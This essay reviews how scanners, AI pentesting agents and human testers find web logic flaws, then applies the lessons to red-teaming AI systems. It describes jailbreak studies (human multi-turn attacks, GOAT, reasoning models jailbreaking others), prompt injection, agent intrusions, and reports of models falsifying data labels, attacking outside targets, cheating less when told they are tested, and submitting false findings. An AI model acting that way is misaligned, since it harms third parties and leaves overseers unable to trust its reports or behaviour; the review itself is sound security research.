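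Many of these candidate rules are accidental. In the JspCart shop, the recordings suggested that a visitor to the page where administrators add settings must be logged in, be an administrator, and have one particular username. The username rule held only because the test scripts used a single administrator account. Waler therefore usually discards a rule unless the code checks it somewhere on a route to the point where the rule applies. It makes an exception for rules that require two stored values to be equal, such as a user's identity in the login session and in the database, because such rules are rarely coincidental.

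Waler then searches for another route on which the rule fails. It explores sequences of page requests using symbols in place of actual inputs, so one run can cover many possible values. The number of combinations grows quickly. On one application, the plain search took 223 minutes and went through 322,637 states, while a version that ignored irrelevant differences needed 529 states and about a minute. In JspCart, Waler found that the menu page checked for an administrator, but the page it linked to checked only that somebody was logged in. An ordinary customer who knew that page's address could therefore change the shop's settings.

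Waler found this real logic flaw without anyone specifying the rule. It supplies the rule needed to recognize the flaw, and its search for a route that breaks the rule helps trigger it. But Waler needs the program's code, so it is not a black-box scanner, and at that time it handled only one type of Java application. It also depends on the programmer having enforced the rule at least once. Felmetsger and colleagues introduce logic flaws with the example of a coupon that customers can use any number of times. If the programmer forgot to limit coupons, the code has no check to support the rule, and Waler would probably discard the rule as another accident.

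Without using the programs' code, Pellegrino and Balzarotti recorded a few ordinary purchases in seven widely used online shop programs. Their tool looked for regularities in the recordings, such as steps that always came in the same order or that no customer took twice. It then generated tests that broke these regularities by repeating a step that customers had taken only once, skipping a step, or carrying a value from one customer's session into another's. These tests could trigger logic flaws because they tried valid actions in the wrong combinations instead of entering hostile text in each field.

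To recognize flaws, the researchers wrote a rule by hand. It required a shop to confirm an order only after the customer had agreed to buy the item and paid that shop its price. The tool generated about 3,100 tests, and 909 of them broke the rule. Because the tool had access only to the web pages, the researchers inspected the shops' orders and accounts by hand. In 849 cases the shop had only displayed something wrong, such as congratulating a customer on a purchase that had not gone through. The other 60 exposed ten previously unknown flaws, five of which, by the researchers' count, let a buyer pay less or nothing. In one, a customer could reuse the payment confirmation from a cheap order to complete an expensive one.

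One written rule was enough to find serious logic flaws in five shop programs, although people still had to separate the real losses from the misleading pages. The rule was fairly general, since any shop should receive payment before it confirms an order.

The tool had most of what it needed to trigger a coupon flaw, because it could repeat steps that customers take only once. Pellegrino and Balzarotti give a discount voucher as an example of such a step. Of their tests, 132 repeated a step like this, but none of the ten flaws came from those tests. The recorded purchases were of one or two items, with no mention of a coupon, so the tool had no voucher step to repeat. The payment rule also did not cover discounts, and the logic it was written in could not check that a payment matched the sum of the items in the cart. To catch WackoPicko's coupon flaw, someone would have had to record a purchase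 with a coupon and add a rule that each order may use it once.

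## Can AI agents now find the web flaws that scanners missed?

A language model can read the words on a page and has learned from text about many shops, so an AI agent built on one might work out for itself the coupon rule that the scanners lacked. Agents should find many of the flaws that scanners missed if the scanners failed because they could not tell what an application is for, but they should miss the same flaws if the limit applies to all automation.

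### Ten professionals and a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents attack a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours for active testing.

The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, which can work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

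Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The table shows the results for the best person and for every agent that submitted anything.

| Tester | Rank out of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
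| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

The mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either difficulty alone or the number of valid findings. But it was competing with individuals, and the ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed.

The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

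GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or last depending on the software around it, so a poor result from one agent is weak evidence of what its model can do. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and the two CyAgent runs in under two hours. They mostly reported what a scanner would have. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled while mapping the network.

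False reports were a clear weakness of ARTEMIS. The ten people submitted 71 findings, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned the code for a successful request. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone using a browser would have seen.

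ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine without a password through a remote-control tool. ARTEMIS reported two minor faults in the same tool and moved on. Text commands did help with an old server whose outdated login page modern browsers refused to open. The professionals gave up on it, while ARTEMIS told its command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

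### Narrow and broad instructions

Lin and colleagues then had the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS look again for four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. For each flaw, the agent got one run of up to two hours at each of five levels of help, from detailed hints down to the name of the machine. With a low, medium or high level of hints, it found the flaw in seven of twelve runs. With only general information or the machine's name, it found the flaw in one of eight. In most of those eight runs it submitted other findings, all minor or unexploitable.

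The researchers conclude that the agent could carry out the attacks but had trouble spotting what to attack. The general pattern supports this, though there were only twenty runs on four flaws and some results look like luck. For example, the agent found the remote-control flaw when told only which machine to examine, but missed it when given the most detailed hints.

The study provides much less evidence about logic flaws. Its full list of findings is largely default passwords, services that require no login, and outdated software, with some cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and nothing like the coupon example. The test was also easier than a real attack because IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

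### Contests and bug bounties

Hack The Box runs contests in which entrants break into machines built for the purpose. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes how PentestGPT v2, an agent developed by the same researchers, entered a 2025 season whose solutions were not yet public. It broke into ten of the thirteen machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. The machines included new chains of attack, so the result is some evidence that agents can handle steps that depend on earlier ones.

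Agents can be much faster and cheaper than people. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), written by the developers of the agent CAI, compares it with human experts on 54 contest challenges. CAI's times on the web challenges totalled about nine minutes, compared with more than eight and a half hours for people. Across all 54 challenges, model fees came to $109, compared with an estimated $17,218 for human labour. The developers concede that CAI did not match people's strategic reasoning.

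These contests remove much of what made flaws hard for scanners to find. Every challenge has a solution, and the entrant usually proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Because an agent can retrieve the flag without knowing which rule it broke, a contest mostly tests whether the agent can reach and trigger a flaw.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, are closer to ordinary testing because the flaws haven't been planted. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, an agent from the startup XBOW reached the top of the global leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The rank is impressive, but it doesn't show which kinds of flaw the agent found, and XBOW has a commercial interest in the result because it sells automated testing.

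Access control flaws remain a serious problem on HackerOne. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) collected the 200 most upvoted public reports of them from January 2021 to January 2026, and 66 were rated high or critical in severity. But readers tend to upvote striking cases, and the ratings don't show whether a person or a program found each flaw.

### Real business-logic flaws

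The most direct test so far is AnonVul, a benchmark built from 132 flaws in real open-source software (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery or Memorization?*). All the flaws became public between January 2025 and March 2026. Each breaks an application-specific rule about users, resources or the order of steps. This definition covers much broken access control as well as violations of business rules.

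One of the flaws was in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Users with read-only rights were supposed to create access tokens, which work like passwords, only for their own accounts. But Graylog checked only whether a user could create tokens, not whose account the token was for. A read-only user could therefore name the administrator's account in an ordinary request and get a token with the administrator's powers. As with the coupon, the reply looked the same as the reply to a legitimate request.

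For each flaw, the researchers wrote a hidden judge, a program that detects the forbidden effect. They removed product names and other clues so that agents could not rely on remembering a published flaw. Each of six agents had one attempt at each flaw without the source code and one with it, limited to 20 minutes and $5 per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 20 per cent of attempts from outside and 27 per cent with the code. The six agents together found 41 of the 132 flaws from outside, and 63 when attempts with the code were also counted. The success rate for a single agent is low, but the scanners did not find the coupon flaw at all. These are real logic flaws, and agents found many of them without access to the code or a rule written by a person.

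Longer attempts helped only a little. Yang and colleagues reran ten of the unsolved flaws with limits of an hour and $50, and added two newer models. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, covering three of the ten flaws, but five of those eight would have fitted within the original limits. The provider's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark has no result for the most advanced model on its list.

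Restoring the software's name had a larger effect, raising the success rate on a selected group of 20 flaws from 21 to 41 per cent. In about a quarter of the attempts with names restored, the agents drew on knowledge of past flaws. For a company testing a shop it wrote itself, 21 per cent is probably the better guide, because no model can have read about that shop's flaws.

No people attempted AnonVul, so its figures don't measure how far agents are behind professionals, who might also find few of these flaws in 20 minutes. The judges gave no credit for other genuine flaws an agent found. But they scored whether the forbidden effect occurred and didn't require agents to submit a demonstration, so the rates may overstate how well agents recognise a flaw unaided.

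### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its agents had got into business systems at Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral made the attempt under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

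*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

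Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into its own software without success. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the work. A spokesperson added that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

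The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept access to data to a minimum. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the *Washington Post*. He considered the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to a Chinese account of the *Post*'s story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

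The case shows that agents can help find a way into a well-defended company through software it bought from a supplier. It doesn't yet show whether they found a logic flaw. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws, and that Cathedral's report is still a draft. It is also unclear who decided to switch from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers', which matters because agents were bad at choosing targets in Lin and colleagues' trials.

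### Where agents still fail

Yang and colleagues read the records of all 1,353 failed attempts in their main experiment and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not working out the rule | 35% | GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea, but never identified that a read-only collaborator should not get an unpublished release |
| Not carrying a test through | 24% | GLM 5.2 kept trying invented order numbers in a shop |
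| Looking in the wrong place | 22% | GPT-5.4 pursued exposed installation files in Moodle instead of testing access to another group's data |
| Misjudging the result | 14% | MiniMax M2.5 took a server's success code as proof, although the page said that access was unauthorised |
| Not using evidence already found | 5% | Kimi K2.6 read code in n8n that lacked a permission check, but never tested whether one user could stop another's job |

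Agents have improved most at reaching flaws. The old scanners often failed to log in, fill a cart or post a comment, while the AI agent ARTEMIS worked for hours across thousands of machines and followed several leads at once. One professional noticed an exposed directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to a similar one. But agents still lose track of what they are doing in long tasks, and they can't yet be relied on to get deep into a network without human help.

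In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of a network, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted testers made more valid findings and covered more machines, and more of them got results on the internal machines, although the highest individual score went to a tester working without AI. When the same assistant ran alone, it got into no internal machines. That was a single run, with a model chosen partly because it rarely refused such work, so stronger models may do better.

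Triggering has improved too, particularly when the agent is told what to look for. With hints, ARTEMIS could exploit all four flaws it had missed. But when agents are unsure, they tend to rule an attack out instead of trying it. *AEGIS* (2026) describes an agent that rejected attacks because a program's version number did not match, though a skilled tester would normally have tried them anyway. Agents can also take steps in the wrong order. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, an agent was supposed to test whether one user could delete another's passkey, a kind of login credential. But it first deleted the passkey while acting as the owner, so there was nothing left to test.

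Recognition remains the weakest of the three, though agents are now far ahead of scanners. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out Gitea's rule about unpublished releases from outside, without being told it, so the old limit was not inherent to automation. But failing to work out the rule was still the most common reason for failure, and agents can't learn a rule from reading a page if only the owner knows it.

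Developers can reduce the simpler mistakes by having a second component check the first. ARTEMIS's reproduction step does this, and *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes a detector for broken access control that proposes flaws and judges them in separate steps. Such checks can more easily detect that a reported login never happened than that a site's owner would have refused a discount.

A person also has to keep the testing within its authorised limits. None of the agents in Lin and colleagues' study strayed outside them, but a researcher watched every session and could stop it. Yu and colleagues found that testing outside the permitted targets rose sharply when people had AI help, so having a person involved was not enough. Fortune (2026) reported three other cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises that were meant to be contained.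 An analysis in VCU News attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator, which left the models with internet access they should not have had. The models used unremarkable methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and systems that required none.

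## What do the web studies predict for tests of AI systems?

A tester looking for failures in an AI system must still reach, trigger and recognise them, but each step involves different work when the target is a language model.

### Reaching, triggering and recognising a failure

Reaching a flaw on a website means getting to the right page in the right state. With a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. An agent's state also includes its memory, its tools and their output. A hostile note saved in its memory may do nothing until the agent reads it days later, much as WackoPicko's stored SQL injection took effect only on a later page.

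Testers who control the setup can often start a test in the state they want to examine. One of OpenAI's tests begins just after a second model has blocked a command, and checks whether the agent tries to get around the block. For another, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent, kept the earlier part of each conversation and had the new model continue from there. Like the recorded purchases that brought scanners to WackoPicko's coupon form, these recordings lead only to states that somebody has already reached.

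A prompt injection is written in ordinary language, so it may contain nothing as distinctive as a script in a comment box. Some of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues collected, for example, presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Another redefined the terms of the task.

The judge has to recognize failures. Giving instructions for making a weapon is wrong in almost any deployment, so one description of that failure can be used in many tests, as one was for cross-site scripting. But offering a discount code is wrong only if the shop's owner would have refused it. People also sometimes notice failures that nobody had thought to describe. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

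### Five predictions

If scanners missed flaws for reasons that also apply to AI systems, five things should be true. Each could turn out false, though they are not forecasts, because researchers have already published results on several of them.

1. Fixed attack sets will make defences look far stronger than adaptive attackers find them. Ready-made attacks worked on WackoPicko's search box but failed where an attack had to fit the application. The prediction fails if adaptive attackers, given the same goals and ample time, do only slightly better than the fixed set against most defences.

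2. People will lead automated attackers by most where an attack takes several dependent turns. Scanners failed to get through previews, uploads and purchases, although AI agents now manage many such sequences, so this prediction starts on weak ground. It fails if people's lead is no larger on attacks that need several turns than on attacks that need one.

3. Where somebody sets the goal in advance and a program can check success, automation will match or pass people. Agents already do well in hacking contests, which meet both conditions. The prediction fails if skilled people keep a clear lead over well-funded automated attackers that have the same targets, similar information and as many attempts.

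4. Automated tools will miss failures defined only by the deployment's rules or context, even when they trigger them. No scanner reported the reusable coupon, and failing to work out the rule was the commonest reason that agents missed real business-logic flaws. To test this, people who know the deployment's rules could read the tool's records. The prediction fails if the tool, without having been given the rules, had already reported most of the failures they find.

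5. People and programs will find partly different failures. Finifter's code review and the Burp scanner shared only 19 of 91 flaws. But people also differ from one another, as the ten professionals on the university network did. The prediction therefore fails if people and programs overlap as much as two comparable teams of people do.

### Computer security or adversarial images?

The prediction about preset goals agrees with a distinction that Nasr and colleagues draw within computer security. They argue that attackers in that field use software for help, but that new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity. The exceptions are attacks that amount to a fairly simple search, such as guessing passwords or fuzzing (feeding a program masses of malformed input until it crashes).

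Research on adversarial images, by contrast, found that algorithms requiring little computation were far better than people at making them. Such an image is altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. An algorithm can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and measure whether the classifier has moved closer to a mistake. Text cannot be adjusted this finely because it consists of separate tokens, and a slight change of wording can change a model's answer unpredictably.

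Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluating defences for language models resembles computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular defence. They limit this conclusion to the time of writing, October 2025. However, their automated attacks got past most of the twelve defences they tested, which complicates the conclusion.

Other comparisons focus more on what testing teams do than on who finds the attacks. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the field and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised development of cyber red-teaming and that the two should merge. In a review they cite, none of the 69 papers on cyber red-teaming described an attack on an AI component.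 All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams carry out.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from software. Its supporters want separate bug bounties and separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems through a supplier's software supports their answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on experience at Microsoft, likewise calls for realistic attacks on whole systems.

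Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that testers concentrate too much on the model, but they object to treating red-teaming as purely adversarial. They want lawyers, managers and others to question a system's assumptions before anyone builds it. This might expose context-dependent failures. For example, a team that questions a shop's owner might ask whether the shopkeeper should be giving discounts to friendly colleagues, which a team imitating thieves may never consider.

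### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a web scanner, which could not read the shop it was attacking, an attacker model can read its target's replies and attack in the same language. It can follow a conversation, change its story after a refusal and use whatever it has been told about the deployment. These abilities should reduce people's advantage at triggering failures, particularly over several turns. They may also help the model recognize failures, if somebody has written down the relevant rules.

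Randomness gives automation another advantage. WackoPicko's coupon flaw worked every time, whereas a language model may answer the same prompt differently on each run. In one simulated research task, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. A person who tried the task a dozen times would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If runs are independent, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such failure is

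ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0017) ≈ 1,760

A program can make that many runs far more easily than a person can. But more runs don't help a program detect a failure it has no rule for, which was also true of the web scanners. Apollo, for example, could count the false labels only because it knew to check for them.

The rules are also often unwritten, and for an AI system this is a problem for the target as well as the tester. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. (The exercises were simulations, so no real target came to harm.)

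Writing a rule down can therefore prevent a failure as well as help a judge recognise it. On the web, the programmer would still have had to turn the coupon rule into code. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a system state what it must never do, because doing so often reveals unstated assumptions.

Developers usually can't repair a model by changing a line of code. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and that image classifiers remain vulnerable after more than a decade of research. But they also name lasting flaws in conventional computing, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers block particular attacks and add other layers of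 protection.

This difference affects how testers count failures. Two prompts that use the same trick in different words could count as one failure or two, and the overlap between the failures people find and those programs find depends on that choice. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general weakness as a class and each particular attack as a separate flaw within it.

Old attacks also stay useful for longer. OpenAI replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that a new model resists them. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of the training data, which makes it harder for a model to pass just by learning one attacker's patterns.

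### Models that notice the test

Web applications generally treat a scanner's requests like anyone else's, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it was already disrupting tests in 2025. Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests (Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison, 2025).

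*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models read up to 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and judged whether each was a test. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest.

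Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The scores also partly reflect writing style, because all the models tended to rate work by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than work by other models.

Counting how often a model's answers mention being tested can miss awareness that the answers don't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. A simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness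 of being tested but did not always express it.

Noticing a test matters most if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

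In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evaluation awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

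Models that suspect they are in a simulation might behave well because they expect a grader, or act recklessly because they believe nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation explained its attacks. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds.

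For jailbreaks, this uncertainty affects refusals more than successful attacks. If a model writes usable instructions for a weapon, they are usable whether or not it believed it was being tested, but a refusal during a test is weaker evidence that it would refuse later. With agents in simulated workplaces, both good and bad behaviour are harder to interpret. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, and said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

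Models seem less likely to recognise a test when it is built from real work. When Astra continued recorded tasks from OpenAI's staff, it showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, though that figure and Apollo's come from different measures. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor on those tasks. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had voiced awareness, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so voiced awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement.

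## Do people still break chat models that automated attacks cannot?

In 2024, people could break chat models that withstood the automated attacks of the day. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four models through an ordinary chat window. Most had already worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released. They tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for jailbreaks.

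The first tester had 30 minutes for each request. If the model gave only part of a harmful answer, a second tester started over. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and a third tester could try if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o made the final check. The results therefore measure the share of requests on which at least one of up to three testers succeeded.

The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with different defences against jailbreaks. Three of the defences (RR, LAT and CYGNET) work on the model's internal activity, while DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to answer. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on all but CYGNET. Because CYGNET is proprietary, they quote its developers' results instead, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

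| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Human attackers had success rates above 70 per cent on three of the four models. Their lead was smallest on DERTA, where the six automated attacks combined came within 20 percentage points.

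Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or five to six each on average. Some come from a separate test of a model that had undergone "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity, but in 240 hours they recovered answers to many more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined.

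The study changed both the attacker and the number of turns. People could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. PAIR revises its prompt after each reply but sends each version in a new conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet public. They warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior.

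Using multiple turns clearly helped the testers, since only about 8 per cent of their successful HarmBench jailbreaks took a single message. Averaged over the four models, these single-message jailbreaks succeeded on about 6 per cent of all requests, close to the best automated attack's success rate on RR and LAT. But nobody had asked the testers to succeed in one message, so their rate could have been higher if they had tried to.

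### Giving programs a conversation

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a conversation helps attackers. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attacker model succeeded 35 per cent of the time with one turn and 86 per cent with five. But *M2S* (2025) condensed jailbreak conversations into single prompts, which often worked as well as the originals or better.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared single prompts with the same attacks spread over several turns. On average, 21.0 per cent of the single prompts and 24.1 per cent of the conversations succeeded, but the results differed greatly between models. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 per cent of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3 per cent only as single prompts. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt.

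These results are compatible if multiple turns matter more for finding an attack than for delivering it. The single prompts in *M2S* came from finished conversations, so somebody had already discovered what to say, whereas AutoAdv's attacker had to work it out using information from each reply. If so, part of the advantage that Li and colleagues' testers had over the programs came from seeing the target's replies, which a program can do too.

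Developers soon built programs that did. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2025) presents an attacker model that receives descriptions of seven attack techniques. Before each message, it reasons about the target's last reply, the techniques available and the next step. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, it succeeded within ten tries on 96 per cent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 91 per cent to Llama 3.1 70B and 94 per cent to GPT-4o. Allowing ten tries raises the success rate a great deal. If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, an attacker that succeeded in a quarter of its tries would succeed within ten tries on 94 per cent of requests.

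Other systems divide the work between several models. One of them, X-Teaming, succeeded on 65 per cent of 200 HarmBench requests, and *AJAR* (2026) reports 76 per cent for a newer system on the same requests. The newer system can return to an earlier point in the conversation, which removes the unsuccessful turns from the target's context. It did this in 36 of the 47 cases where it succeeded and X-Teaming failed.

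Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can attack other models with very little setup. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four of them written instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of them also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

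The headline success rate of 97 per cent means that at least one attacker succeeded against at least one target for 68 of the 70 requests. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90 per cent of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes switched from attempting the jailbreak to defending against it. The targets differed even more. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 was jailbroken on 90 per cent of requests, GPT-4o on 61 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3 per cent.

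When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the target models the requests without any persuasion, no model gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4 per cent of them. Persuasion therefore made a large difference, although the attackers mostly used techniques from their instructions and showed little creativity.

Training can improve such attackers further. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes one that learns both what to say next and when to stop. Earlier methods fixed the stopping point in advance or left it to a judge. The trained attacker had the highest first-attempt success rate of the methods compared and used almost the fewest turns.

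None of these experiments had people and a conversational program attack the same targets. GOAT's 94 per cent on GPT-4o can't be compared with the 70 per cent that people reached on CYGNET, because CYGNET had a special defence and GPT-4o did not. The prediction that people's advantage is largest over several turns therefore remains untested for jailbreaks. Its main support was the large gap that Li and colleagues found, but they compared people who had several turns with programs that had one.

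### When attackers choose whether to automate

On one public platform, users who automated their attacks did better than those who typed them. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a site run by their security company, Dreadnode. In many of the challenges, users try to make a chatbot reveal a secret it has been told to keep. These attacks are closer to direct prompt injections than to requests for harmful content, and users know at once whether an attack has worked.

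Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for users working by hand. Each pairing of a user and a challenge counts once in these figures, however many attempts the user made. Fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues used the logs to infer which activity was automated. They split each user's activity into sessions wherever the user paused for more than five minutes. A session with over 1,000 requests, or over 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer requests counted as manual. A classifier flagged suspicious sessions among the rest, based on signs such as regular timing, and two language models then reviewed them. A flagged session counted as automated if either model labeled it that way. In total, 868 of 19,823 sessions counted as automated.

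These rules can classify a persistent person's session as automated. Any session that ran past 1,000 requests counts as automated, even if a person typed them all, while a person who gave up after five attempts counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, 59 times the manual average of 8, but their success rate was less than 1.5 times as high. People working by hand may well have been more successful per attempt.

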